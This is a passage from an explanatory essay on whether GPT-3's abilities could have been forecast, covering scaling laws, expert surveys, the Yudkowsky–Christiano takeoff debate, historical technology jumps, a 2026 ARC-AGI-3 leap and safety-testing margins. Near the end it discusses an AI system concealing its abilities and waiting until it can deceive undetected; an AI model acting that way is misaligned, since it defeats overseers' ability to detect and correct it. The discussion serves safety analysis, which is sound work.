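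They did have a reason to connect loss with understanding. A program can predict a good deal from shallow associations, such as "milk" appearing soon after "cow", but they argued that beyond a certain point it can improve only by understanding what the text means. Their results gave little sign that this point was close. When they trained the network on about ten times as much text, its loss fell only from 1.60 to 1.55 bits per character on Wikipedia and from 1.48 to 1.47 on the *New York Times*. They concluded that 100 MB was enough to train a network of that size fairly well.

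The first forecast with a usable formula came from the Chinese internet company Baidu. *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (Hestness, Narang and colleagues, 2017) reported that error fell along a power law in translation, language modelling, image processing and speech recognition. Kaplan and colleagues later fitted the same kind of curve to language models. The Baidu team could therefore predict error more than a year before GPT-2 was released, and they stressed the importance of continued growth in computing. But the same type of curve described speech, images and text, so it gave no particular reason to expect a program that could write essays.

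In January 2020, Kaplan and colleagues wrote that their results "strongly suggest that larger models will continue to perform better". One of their formulas gives the loss for a training budget of C petaflop/s-days:

L = (3.1 × 10⁸ / C)^0.050

Training GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days of compute, for which the formula gives a loss of 1.76, or a perplexity of about 5.8. The formula assumes that developers use their compute as efficiently as possible, so a real model should do slightly worse. A reader of the paper who knew how much compute OpenAI would use could have forecast GPT-3's loss quite well four months before its release.

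Someone who had read Kaplan and colleagues' paper still couldn't have predicted what GPT-3 would write. They left open whether a lower loss would lead to better results on useful language tasks. They also warned that smooth improvement could hide apparent changes in kind, just as steady economic growth doesn't reveal the inventions behind it.

They also weren't certain that the trend in loss would continue. At around 10,000 petaflop/s-days their formulas contradicted each other, because the loss predicted from compute fell below the minimum that should be possible with the amount of training text. They thought this figure could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. GPT-3 used about a third of that compute, so the trend might have broken before reaching it.

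None of these three papers forecast fluent text or named an ability that a larger model would gain. Informal remarks were bolder but no more specific. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Gwern (2020) quotes Sutskever, by then at OpenAI, as saying in summer 2019 that if you give a network enough compute and data, "it will do amazing things". Gwern knew of no one who had predicted in numbers that GPT-3's abilities would appear when they did.

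Even Gwern had expected less, because the results of earlier large models, including T5 and Turing-NLG, had suggested that the gains were starting to shrink and that by 100 billion parameters it might be hard to justify building anything larger.

*The Scaling Hypothesis* seems to overstate how much the loss fell. It gives GPT-2's loss as 3.3 and GPT-3's as 1.73, and concludes that GPT-3 cut the loss in half. But the first figure is in bits, and the second appears to use natural logarithms. In natural logarithms GPT-2's loss is about 2.3, so the reduction was closer to 25%. A forecaster would have had to predict a large change in writing from a fairly modest drop in loss.

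### Researchers who expected a different route

Other researchers concluded from the same failures that models needed new components. Paperno and colleagues introduced LAMBADA in 2016 with the example of a chatbot that says it is a lawyer when someone asks about its job, and a doctor when the person asks again in different words. Each answer is fine on its own, but together they are incoherent. They wrote that much research therefore aimed to build systems that keep more of the context in memory and perhaps reason about it in simple ways. They hoped LAMBADA would encourage new models with a genuine understanding of broad context.

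Paperno and colleagues were suggesting where to look for improvements, not predicting that larger models would fail. They were right about memory, which attention improved, but GPT-2 and GPT-3 had no separate component for reasoning. They also noticed that a language model needs only raw text, so researchers can train it on almost unlimited data. This advantage later became very important.

Graves made a stronger claim in 2013, calling it futile to expect meaningful language from a machine with no experience of the world. If "meaningful" describes how the text reads, GPT-3's news articles proved him wrong.

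Gary Marcus, a psychologist and longtime critic of neural networks, tested GPT-2 in January 2020 by asking it to finish short passages. In one, six frogs are on a log, two leave and three join. GPT-2 gave the new total as seventeen. Marcus argued that predicting words was the wrong foundation for intelligence, and that researchers should build systems with explicit knowledge and reasoning.

GPT-3 didn't change Marcus's mind. In August 2020, he and the computer scientist Ernest Davis gave it a story about someone who adds a teaspoon of grape juice to cranberry juice and drinks it. In GPT-3's continuation, the drinker died. Later models handle simple questions of both kinds, but the training data for some of them may include Marcus's published examples, so new questions are a fairer test.

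In 2020, the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system trained only on text can't learn what the text means, because it never encounters the things that words refer to. In an appendix, they asked GPT-2 to complete "Three plus five equals". It failed, and they argued that no model trained purely on text could solve the problem.

The GPT-3 paper appeared before Bender and Koller presented this argument at a conference that July. GPT-3 got every two-digit addition in OpenAI's test right when the prompt included solved examples, and about three quarters right without them. Bender and Koller can still defend their broader argument by denying that a correct sum shows any grasp of meaning, but then they can no longer use it to predict what a model will write.

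### What surveys found

People who make bold public predictions may not be typical of their field, so surveys are a useful check. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues surveyed researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences. In May and June 2016, they contacted 1,634 people with questions about 32 milestones for AI, and 352 replied. For each milestone, Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's estimates and averaged the curves. The median date for a milestone is the year when the average probability reached 50%.

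The median forecast was 2024 for translating languages, 2026 for writing a high-school essay and 2049 for writing a bestselling book. The translation only had to be as good as a fluent but untrained person's, and computers seem to have reached that level for major languages roughly on time, although there is no agreed test. The essay had to earn a high grade in a history class and get past a plagiarism checker. Students could get essays like that from ChatGPT by early 2023, a few months after OpenAI released it. The forecast was about three years too late, a modest error over ten years.

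As a group, machine learning researchers in 2016 were roughly right about when AI would write good school essays. They expected it within a decade, though the best language models at the time could hardly finish a sensible sentence. Grace and colleagues didn't ask them how AI would reach the milestones, so a researcher could have expected essays by 2026 and still been astonished that they came from an enlarged next-word predictor. The researchers were too optimistic about some other tasks, such as folding laundry, which they expected a robot to do as well and as fast as a shop worker by about 2022. No robot did.

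These medians aren't very reliable. For some milestones, as few as 24 people gave an estimate. The wording of questions also affected the forecasts. Grace and colleagues asked most participants when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, and the average forecast reached 50% after 45 years. They asked others almost the same question, about every occupation instead of every task, and the average forecast took 122 years to reach 50%.

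A second survey ran mainly in September and October 2019, between the releases of GPT-2 and GPT-3. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) analysed forecasts from 296 researchers, whose median date for AI writing a bestselling novel was 2034. Zhang and colleagues give the 2016 survey's median as 2059, while Grace and colleagues reported 2049, possibly because Zhang's group combined the old answers differently. Either way, the median moved at least 15 years earlier in a little over three years. Zhang and colleagues suggest that progress with transformers may be the reason. Before GPT-3 came out, many researchers had apparently noticed how quickly language models were improving.

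But they hardly changed their views about AI in general. The median date for human-level AI went from 2058 to 2060. Among the 49 people who answered both surveys, it went from 2062 to 2076, though with so few this could be chance. The form of the question had a much larger effect. Participants asked for the years when the probability would reach 10%, 50% and 90% gave timelines 57% shorter than those asked for probabilities for fixed years.

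In 2022, two years after GPT-3, Julian Michael and colleagues surveyed language researchers. Only 17% agreed that scaled-up versions of existing methods could solve practically any important problem in their field this century. Respondents had greatly underestimated their colleagues' doubts about scale, guessing that 47% would agree. We can't yet tell who was right, because the question covers the rest of the century.

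### Why the signs were easy to miss

Before 2019, few people needed to know how well a language model could write, because language models were mainly used as components of speech recognition and translation systems. Sutskever and colleagues gave two practical uses for their network: compressing files and helping people with physical disabilities use computers. They mentioned generating text only after these, and wrote that the quality of the output surprised them. A slightly lower loss improves compression even if the model can't write a coherent page.

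Anyone who read the samples saw nonsense, and the average loss gave little indication of how close the models were to writing coherently. If a model writes that a woman is alive and ten sentences later calls her dead, *The Scaling Hypothesis* estimates that the mistake adds less than a ten-thousandth of a bit per character to the average loss.

Standard tests weren't much more informative. Gwern found GPT-3's jokes, poems and working code far more impressive than its test scores, and thought nothing in its results on LAMBADA or similar tests would have led a reader to expect output like this.

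Few groups could afford to find out what a much larger model would do. Gwern cites an estimate of about $5 million for training GPT-3, which is more than a university laboratory could risk on one experiment. Large companies had the money, though. Google's DeepMind had used 1,860 petaflop/s-days, about half as much compute as GPT-3, on AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. No company had yet used that much compute on predicting text.

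*The Scaling Hypothesis* blames a lack of belief in scaling. In Gwern's view, DeepMind thought that progress depended on finding the right algorithms, while Google's other AI researchers preferred projects with an early practical use. These are an outsider's guesses. In their support, nobody else had announced a model of the same general type with more than Turing-NLG's 17 billion parameters by late October 2020, five months after the GPT-3 paper. But five months is a short time to plan, pay for and train such a model.

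Researchers also had good reasons to doubt the argument for scale. Even if a model must understand text to predict it perfectly, companies may never be able to afford a model that comes close to perfect prediction. In *larger language models may disappoint you*, nost (2021) points out that the argument has practical consequences if ten times more compute makes a model noticeably smarter, but not if that takes 100 tenfold increases. Before GPT-3, Gwern also worried that a model might need more text than people have ever written, or might keep memorizing facts and never learn to reason.

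Researchers had also learned from the history of AI to distrust optimists. In the 1970s Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of the field, predicted that within three to eight years a machine would have the general intelligence of an average human being, and would read Shakespeare, grease a car and tell a joke. Carlini (2025), in *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"*, quotes this forecast and adds that expert systems, which relied on symbolic reasoning, later failed too. Someone who remembered those failures could reasonably suspect that neural networks would also fail.

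Nicholas Carlini, who studies the security of machine learning systems, went back to talks he had given between about 2018 and 2021 and found that he had been "clearly and obviously wrong" about language models. He had thought of them as fun toys that might help with particular tasks, such as translation or judging whether a review is positive. GPT-2 and GPT-3 didn't change his mind, and neither did Google's PaLM, which could explain jokes. He remembers finding the joke explanations cute and waiting for the model to do something useful.

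Around 2021, Carlini thought it obvious that a model trained to predict the next token could not stay coherent for more than a few paragraphs. He was also fairly sure that such a model would never form an internal picture of the world. GPT-3 had by then been writing 500-word news articles for about a year, so his limit on coherence was only a little beyond what a model could already do. He had based that limit on what next-token prediction seemed to allow, not on evidence that progress was slowing.

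Carlini now argues that such limits are only assumptions. Physics explains why a hot-air balloon can't reach the Moon, but no comparable law sets a maximum for language models. He still expects something to stop their rapid improvement eventually, but has no idea what.

His account is a recollection from several years later, so it can't count as a dated forecast. It is more trustworthy than most recollections because he checked his old talks and the story doesn't flatter him. It describes only one researcher's reasoning, but that reasoning resembles what Marcus, and Bender and Koller, published at the time. They all started from how a model learns and concluded that it could never do certain things.

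### Forecasts since GPT-3

After GPT-3, forecasters knew much better what a large language model could do, but they still disagreed about what the next one would do. In July 2021 nost predicted that future models would be "highly impactful, but banal". They would automate the routine language tasks that people could already imagine giving to GPT-3, but they would remain weak at abstract reasoning compared with their other abilities and wouldn't be smart in any way that GPT-3 was not.

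nost based this partly on a comparison in the GPT-3 paper. On most tasks, GPT-3 with a prompt of solved examples did about as well as BERT-Large, a model some 500 times smaller that researchers had trained further on each task. Either the prompts were hiding most of what GPT-3 could do, or its enormous size had added little. nost thought nobody knew which, but corrected this when posting the draft that November. A paper from March 2021 had described a better way of drawing out what GPT models know, with which they matched BERT models of similar size.

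The forecast about routine tasks was good, but the one about reasoning was not. In March 2025, Carlini wrote that language models solved mathematics problems at the level of early PhD students. To reach that level, developers had made models larger, but they had also given models such as OpenAI's o1 and o3 extra training that rewarded correct solutions, and let them write out hundreds or thousands of tokens of working before answering. nost was writing about larger versions of GPT-3, so the later results don't fully settle whether that narrower forecast was wrong.

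In August 2021 the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt had professional forecasters predict the best scores on several AI tests. One was MATH, a set of school mathematics competition problems, on which the best model then scored 6.9%. The forecasters expected 12.7% by the end of June 2022 and 52% by June 2025. Google's model Minerva scored 50.3% in June 2022, so progress they had expected to take about four years took less than one. On MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects, they expected 57.1% by June 2022, and the best model scored 67.5%.

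The forecasters overestimated progress on another test in the same contest, which measured how well a program recognises images that someone has altered slightly to fool it. So they had missed a particular acceleration in mathematics and reasoning with text, rather than underestimating AI in general.

Forecasters also missed badly on mathematics in a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute held in 2022. AI experts on average gave an 8.6% chance that an AI system would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of prediction, gave it 2.3%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025. One unlikely event can't show that a forecaster's probabilities are bad, since something with a 2.3% chance should happen about once in 43 tries. But progress on MATH had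 also been faster than forecasters expected.

Enthusiasts have a mixed record too. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, Gwern made a long list of forecasts in May 2022 and later added notes on how they turned out. Gwern named mathematics as a possible surprise about a month before Minerva's result. Computer-generated video and music also arrived much as Gwern predicted.

Several other forecasts were too optimistic. Gwern expected the largest image models to become resistant, without special effort, to deliberately altered pictures. According to the note from 2025, this is unproven and researchers have largely abandoned the question. Gwern also thought that training models online would naturally lead them to learn continually from new experience. Research supports this prediction, according to the note, but nobody uses the approach in practice.

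Gwern's most important error, according to the essay, was predicting that the largest companies would be too afraid of bad publicity to give the public direct access to their best models. OpenAI released ChatGPT six months later, and its popularity pushed competitors to do the same. Gwern notes that nobody inside or outside OpenAI had foreseen how popular a somewhat improved model with a more convenient web page would be.

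## Whether the episode shows that future abilities can arrive suddenly

When a critic points out something that AI systems can't do, someone often replies that critics could have said the same about writing in 2018. The reply depends on four premises:

1. The text that earlier models wrote gave little sign of what came next.
2. Well-placed people did not predict which abilities would appear.
3. The change was fast compared with the time people needed to respond to it.
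4. Conditions today are similar enough for something like it to happen again.

People draw two conclusions from these premises. The weaker one is that what AI systems fail at now is poor evidence of what they will be able to do in two years. The stronger one is that large, abrupt jumps in ability are likely. The weaker conclusion could be true even if AI improved slowly from now on, because it only concerns how much we can infer from a failure. The stronger conclusion is a forecast, so it also needs evidence about how often jumps happen.

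Today's failures are little help in predicting which abilities AI systems will gain soon. Suppose that systems lack 100 abilities and will gain 40 of them within two years. They fail at all 100 now, so the failures can't help anyone pick out the 40. In 2018, language models could not stay on a subject, and image-recognition programs could not handle pictures slightly altered to fool them. Both problems looked stubborn. Language models had largely overcome theirs by 2020, while altered pictures still had no accepted solution in 2025.

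### What people could have known

The clearest objection to the first premise is that loss curves did give a sign. Anyone who knew OpenAI's budget could have used Kaplan and colleagues' formula to forecast GPT-3's loss, but not what GPT-3 would be able to write. Anthropic's 2022 memo *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, which summarises the paper by Ganguli and colleagues, makes the same distinction between general performance and particular abilities. Anthropic also thought that the predictable trend encouraged companies to invest in larger models, because they knew these would be better in general, even though nobody could foresee their particular abilities.

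nost argued that the text itself was a sign, at least by 2019. In nost's view, most of the advance came with the smallest of the new transformers, such as BERT-Base and the smallest GPT-2, and larger models mainly "de-noise" abilities that the small ones already have. LAMBADA gives this some support, since the smallest GPT-2 improved more on the standard models of 2016 than GPT-3 later improved on it. So the first premise holds for someone who read samples in 2017, but not for someone who had read GPT-2's story about the unicorns.

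However, removing noise can make a model much more useful. If one model writes a good page one time in ten and another does so nine times in ten, they may have the same underlying ability, but only the second is much use without an editor. Someone who saw GPT-2's best samples knew roughly what kind of text was possible, but not when a model would produce it reliably.

In *Why Science-Fiction Scenarios of AI's Emergent Behavior Are Likely to Remain Fictional* (2024), the computer scientist Andrew Ng argues that much of the surprise was among the public. He places BERT, GPT-1, GPT-2 and GPT-3 on a continuous spectrum and says that many people in the field thought GPT-3 was promising long before ChatGPT. Similarly, he says, the public was astonished when Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, but Go programs had been improving for years.

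Ng is probably right that ChatGPT's sudden fame is poor evidence of a sudden technical advance. But the second premise doesn't depend on ChatGPT. GPT-3 came out two and a half years earlier and surprised specialists, who didn't need a convenient web page to try it. Placing four models on a spectrum in 2024 is also easier than predicting in 2018 what the last of them would do. The researchers surveyed in 2016 were roughly right about school essays, but nobody is known to have published a list of GPT-3's abilities in advance.

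### Whether there was time to respond

GPT-3 arrived about three and a half years earlier than it could have if training compute had grown at its usual rate. Whether that left too little time to respond depends on who had to respond and what they had to do.

Other companies responded quickly. By January 2022, developers in the United States, China, South Korea, Israel and Britain had built nine more models with over 100 billion parameters, according to a chart in Anthropic's memo. A government that wanted to control who built such models would have had less than two years to act before they spread. The European Union's AI Act took more than three years to enter into force, from April 2021, when the Commission proposed it, to August 2024.

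A company that only has to decide whether to release its own model can act much faster. Ng thinks there will generally be enough time, because harmful abilities will also grow gradually. He expects companies to notice problems early if they keep monitoring and red-teaming their systems (deliberately trying to make them misbehave). GPT-3's history fits his view fairly well, since the general public didn't get easy access to a similar model until ChatGPT. But the delay was OpenAI's choice, and a company under more pressure from competitors might have released the model at once.

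The third premise is therefore true for laws and treaties, but doubtful for decisions inside a company.

### Yudkowsky and Christiano on gradual and abrupt progress

Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated whether AI progress will be abrupt in an online exchange that used GPT-3 as one example. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI will probably kill everyone, expects abrupt change. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who used to work at OpenAI, expects gradual change.

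In 2018, Christiano predicted that the world's economic output would double over a complete four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Astral Codex Ten's summary of the debate, gives the current doubling time as about 25 years. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, compared with about 3% now, so even the change Christiano considered gradual would be extraordinarily fast. He gave abrupt change a probability of about one in three.

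His main argument is that before anyone can build an extremely powerful system, someone can build a slightly worse one that would already be very valuable. He imagines AI that makes all AI research twice as fast, then perhaps twice as fast again after six months, and again after another three. If each doubling takes half as long as the one before, the whole series fits into a year. Yet at every point, an earlier system could do nearly the same thing, only more slowly.

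Yudkowsky replies that smooth changes in a technology can have abrupt effects. One of his examples is a nuclear chain reaction. If each neutron leads to an average of 0.999 new neutrons, the reaction shrinks about 22,000-fold over 10,000 generations, but if the average is 1.001, it grows by about the same factor. He adds that the Wright brothers' earlier prototypes weren't aeroplanes that flew 80% slower, and that no cryptocurrency from the year before Bitcoin had 95% of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions. He also says that many abilities seemed to "click" at once between GPT-2 and GPT-3.

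He also thinks people can nearly always find a smooth curve afterwards. Astral Codex Ten illustrates this with an imaginary AI whose IQ triples every year. Its rise from 5 to 15 results in a paper in a minor journal, while its later rise from 66 to 200 transforms society. The growth rate is the same in both years, but nobody knew at the time what to measure.

Human evolution is the hardest example for Christiano. According to Astral Codex Ten, the number of neurons roughly quadrupled between rhesus monkeys and chimpanzees, and again between chimpanzees and humans, but only the second increase led to mathematics and spaceships. Christiano answers that natural selection wasn't selecting chimpanzees for their ability to develop technology. A quality that nobody is trying to improve can change quickly once it starts to matter. Astral Codex Ten compares this to a company with excellent products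 whose sales jump overnight when it finally sets up a sales department. Christiano expects AI companies to work hard on whatever makes their systems useful, which would leave few such easy gains.

Few people were trying to make language models write well before 2019, so the models resembled the company without a sales department. Christiano explains the rapid progress in Go by saying that individuals wrote the earlier programs and a large laboratory then took up the work. He expects faster gains wherever people have spent little so far. GPT-3 fits this pattern, since companies had spent much less on predicting text before it.

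Christiano and Yudkowsky couldn't agree on a test of their views. Christiano predicted that Codex, OpenAI's model for writing code, would earn a modest amount at first and that its revenue would then about double each year. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to be very surprised by five years of stagnation or by a massive leap in two. Christiano objected that Yudkowsky couldn't claim events had proved him right unless he said beforehand what he expected. The objection is fair, because a jump supports a theory only if it was more likely under that theory than under the alternatives.

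GPT-3 doesn't settle the dispute between Christiano and Yudkowsky. Its loss stayed on the scaling curve and its budget explains most of the speed of the gain, as Christiano would expect. But Yudkowsky's point also holds, because no one could tell from the curve which abilities would come with the lower loss.

### How often technologies have jumped

GPT-3 is one case, and people discuss it because it was surprising. Suppose AI systems might gain any of 50 abilities, each with a 5% chance of arriving suddenly in a given two-year period. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one arrives suddenly is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. People would nearly always have a recent example to cite, even though any particular ability was unlikely to arrive suddenly. The same calculation should worry anyone responsible for safety, because it also means that some ability will probably arrive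 suddenly, and nobody knows which.

A better estimate needs more cases. *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020), by the research group AI Impacts, covers 38 trends in technologies such as ships, bridges, explosives and telegraphs. It measures each jump in years of progress at the previous rate, minus the years that actually passed. For example, if a record was rising by 2 units a year and then rose by 200 units in five years, it made 100 years of progress in five, which is a jump of 95 years.

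AI Impacts found ten events that clearly put progress more than a century ahead of the past trend. Nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in energy per weight of explosive, and the first transatlantic telegraph cable was 2,085 years ahead of the trend in message speed. About 32% of the trends studied had at least one such jump. AI Impacts had looked for technologies that seemed likely to have jumped, so it treats such figures as a loose upper bound for similar trends. Even among these trends, only 1.4% of new data points were large, clear jumps.

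Neither of the two AI trends had a jump of ten years or more. Ratings of the best chess programs rose from 1984 to 2018 without one. Image recognition did not have one either when AlexNet, the neural network that started the deep learning boom, won a major contest in 2012, although AI Impacts had only two years of earlier results for comparison.

Jumps were also more common in single features of a product, such as the size of ships, than in measures of how well a product did its job, such as the amount of cotton a worker could clean in a day. Of 16 trends of the first kind, 11 had a jump of over a century. None of the six trends of the second kind did, and only two had a jump of more than ten years. Coherent writing seems closer to the second kind, but six trends are too few to rely on.

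The size of a jump also depends on the trend line it is measured against. The steamship *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size, but only 11 or 13 years ahead of a steeper curve that fits the earlier data too.

By these standards, GPT-3 hardly counts as a jump. It was about three and a half years ahead of the trend in training compute, and AI Impacts recorded only jumps of more than ten years. So neither GPT-3 nor the wider historical record is a good reason to expect very large jumps in any particular ability. But a ten-year threshold is less suitable for AI than for bridges, because losing three and a half years of warning is serious if a law takes three years to pass.

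### Whether today's conditions are similar

The growth in spending between 2018 and 2020 can't easily happen again. Training compute grew about 2,000-fold in the two years from GPT-1 to GPT-3, which OpenAI could afford because GPT-1 was so cheap. A company that now spends $1 billion on training a model would have to spend $2 trillion to repeat the increase at the same prices. There is also no obvious replacement for the transformer that has yet to be tried at scale. These are good reasons to doubt the fourth premise, and Christiano's theory implies that a field with so much money should have fewer jumps.

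However, a well-funded field can still contain neglected methods. In September 2024 OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which write out their working at length before they answer. The Epoch Capabilities Index, produced by the research institute Epoch AI, combines results from many tests into a single score. Since that release, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without this kind of reasoning. A forecast that assumed the slower pace would have been about 16 points too low after two years, more than a year of progress at the faster pace.

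Since then, the index has risen steadily. OpenAI's o1 scored 142.7 in December 2024. At 14 points a year, the best model of early September 2026 should have scored about 167. Epoch AI's score for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released that month, was 167. Judged by this index alone, AI no longer appears to make sudden leaps.

### A steady index and a leap on ARC-AGI-3

The same model also scored far higher on another test than leading models had six months earlier. Buntz (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*, describes ARC-AGI-3 as a set of unfamiliar games that AI systems have to explore without instructions, working out the rules and goals as they play. People can solve all of them. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the test in March 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score of the leading AI models, at 0.50%.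 In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%. Greg Kamradt of the foundation called the result "a meaningful step change" in a statement that OpenAI published.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* also gives Astra a score of 99.9% with a different harness, the software that connects a model to the games and manages what it remembers. The standard harness carries forward notes that the model selects, while the other one also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between steps. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that news reports compared the 99.9% with the 7.8% that an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored with the standard harness. The fair comparison uses the standard harness for both models, and the score still rises eightfold, from 7.8% to 62.7%.

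The steady index and the leap are compatible because an index smooths out jumps on individual tests. Suppose an index is the average of ten tests. Each test goes from 0 to 100% within six months, and whenever one reaches 100%, the next starts to rise. The index then rises steadily by 10 points every six months, even though every test has a leap. Epoch AI's calculation is more complicated than an average, but the effect is similar. A model can improve at its usual overall rate while its score on one new test jumps.

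Scores are more likely to leap on tests built from tasks that current models fail. ARC Prize picked games that people could solve and the models of the time could not, and LAMBADA left out passages that were easy for simple models. Scores on such tests start near zero, where even a large improvement in the models may hardly show.

The leap disappears if we treat each score as a chance of success and convert it to odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Claude Opus 5 had scored 30.2% in July 2026. The odds were 0.005 in March, 0.43 in July and 1.7 in September. They grew 86-fold in about four months, then about fourfold in six weeks, so they roughly tripled every month in both periods.

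But in March forecasters had only one score, which gave no indication of how fast the odds would grow, so they couldn't have predicted the September score from it. If the odds had grown by 20% a month, the best score in September would have been about 1.5%. The curve looks smooth only in hindsight and only on a scale chosen to make it so, as Yudkowsky would expect. By July, though, a forecaster using this scale could have made a good guess about September, which supports Christiano's habit of extending trends.

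The fourth premise is partly true, because a 2,000-fold rise in spending is unlikely to recur soon and general progress has been steady for two years. But failure at a task in March 2026 was still a very poor guide to whether models would fail at it in September. For particular abilities, the weak conclusion holds at least as well in 2026 as it did in 2020.

### An ability that has improved slowly

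Other abilities have improved much less. One is learning from experience, meaning getting better at a hard task through repeated attempts. Gwern's 2022 forecast of continual learning had not come true in practice by 2025. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports on EBR-bench, which uses a complex board game to test how well AI systems learn from experience. The results suggested that they still struggled to do so in July 2026.

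The EBR-bench results came out two months before GPT-6 Astra, and a single set of results can't show a rate of improvement. ARC-AGI-3 also requires a kind of learning from experience, because players have to work out the rules as they go, and Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of its levels. EBR-bench may therefore be the next test on which scores rise sharply, or it may measure something that Astra also lacks, and we can't tell which from the failures of earlier models.

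Even general progress has had slow periods. The same newsletter reports that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, led the Capabilities Index for a record length of time. Someone who expected abrupt jumps because of GPT-3 would not have seen them for much of that period.

### Whether writing well is a sign of intelligence

The argument also assumes that an advance in writing is evidence about other abilities. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) warns against confusing capability with intelligence. Calculators have long been better than people at arithmetic, but nobody calls them intelligent. For Krakauer and colleagues, intelligence means solving many kinds of problem quickly and with little effort, using a few compact ideas that carry over from one problem to another. Physicists, for example, use the same inverse-square law for gravity, electric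 charge and sound. Krakauer and colleagues think language models may instead have learned a huge collection of separate skills from vast amounts of text.

Krakauer and colleagues also consider the evidence for sudden new abilities incomplete. To show that an ability is really new, researchers would have to establish that it is general, that simpler models lack it and that the model hasn't just memorized similar examples. Krakauer and colleagues say that nobody has conclusively verified any of this. They add that an abrupt improvement needn't involve any deep change. For example, a program may do nothing useful until a programmer adds the last missing piece, and then work perfectly.

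This is a strong objection to the idea that GPT-3 was a step towards general intelligence and that the next step might therefore reach it. It counts much less against the weak conclusion, which is about what systems can do. A model that can break into computer networks is dangerous whether it uses a few compact ideas or thousands of separate tricks.

Some of the evidence has also changed since Krakauer and colleagues wrote their paper. ARC Prize observed that GPT-6 Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules and invented its own shorthand for keeping track of them. That resembles the economy Krakauer and colleagues associate with intelligence. But they want evidence of compact ideas inside the network, and the shorthand is only in the model's written output. They also count energy as part of the effort, and Astra's run with the standard harness cost about $26,000.

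### What this means for testing and safety margins

If the weak conclusion is right, the results of safety tests go out of date quickly. A finding that last year's model couldn't help someone carry out a cyberattack is weak evidence that this year's can't. Developers therefore need to repeat their tests for every new model. They should also run them during training, because their own staff may start using a model long before its release.

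Testers also have to make sure that a model that fails a task is really unable to do it. nost points out that a language model learns to guess how a text will continue, including the mistakes its author would probably make, so it may do badly on a task it could do well. Animal researchers avoid this problem by putting food at the end of a maze, which gives the animal a reason to show what it can do. The equivalent for a language model is further training on examples of the task.

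The choice of harness matters for the same reason. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with the other, and TNW reports that it scored 96.7% with the second even with its reasoning effort set to "none". Testers should use the same harness for both models to compare them fairly, but they should use the best harness they can find to learn how dangerous a model could be, because a determined criminal would do the same.

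A safety margin is the distance between the level of ability at which a developer takes action and the level that would be dangerous. If progress is steady, the developer can estimate how large it has to be:

margin = yearly gain × (years between tests + years needed to add safeguards)

Suppose a company tests every six months and needs another three to add safeguards. At 14 points a year, it needs a margin of about 10.5 points on the Capabilities Index. But that figure describes average progress, and the danger may come from one ability. On ARC-AGI-3, scores went from almost nothing to 62.7% in about six months, so the whole rise could have happened between two of the company's tests. The weak conclusion is therefore a reason to test more often and to use tests that give partial credit.

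If the strong conclusion is right, no margin based on past trends is safe, because a dangerous ability could appear in full between one test and the next. Developers would need safeguards in place before they saw any sign of it. Similarly, according to Astral Codex Ten, gradual progress in AI in general would let researchers experiment on systems slightly less capable than people and give governments time to act. If progress were abrupt, researchers would have to prepare everything in advance and couldn't learn from trial and error.

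Yudkowsky adds that a system might hide its abilities. A system that expected to conceal only 95% of what it was doing would have a reason to wait, while one certain of concealing everything would act, so people might see no warning from the weaker system. Ng expects clumsy deception to come first. He describes a game of hide-and-seek in which his five-year-old daughter told her brother to mislead him, but whispered loudly enough for him to hear. This is reassuring about systems that try to deceive people before they are good at it, but less so about a system with a reason to avoid being caught, which might not try until it could succeed.

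Some measures make sense whichever conclusion is right. In 2022 Anthropic recommended better public tools for evaluating models, more research on abrupt jumps and more sharing of red-teaming methods. Cheap precautions can be worthwhile even if jumps are unlikely. If a safeguard costs $10 million and would prevent $10 billion of harm, it pays for itself if the chance of that harm is above 0.1%. Delaying a major model by a year might cost billions, so that decision depends heavily on whether the chance of a dangerous jump is 1% or 30%.
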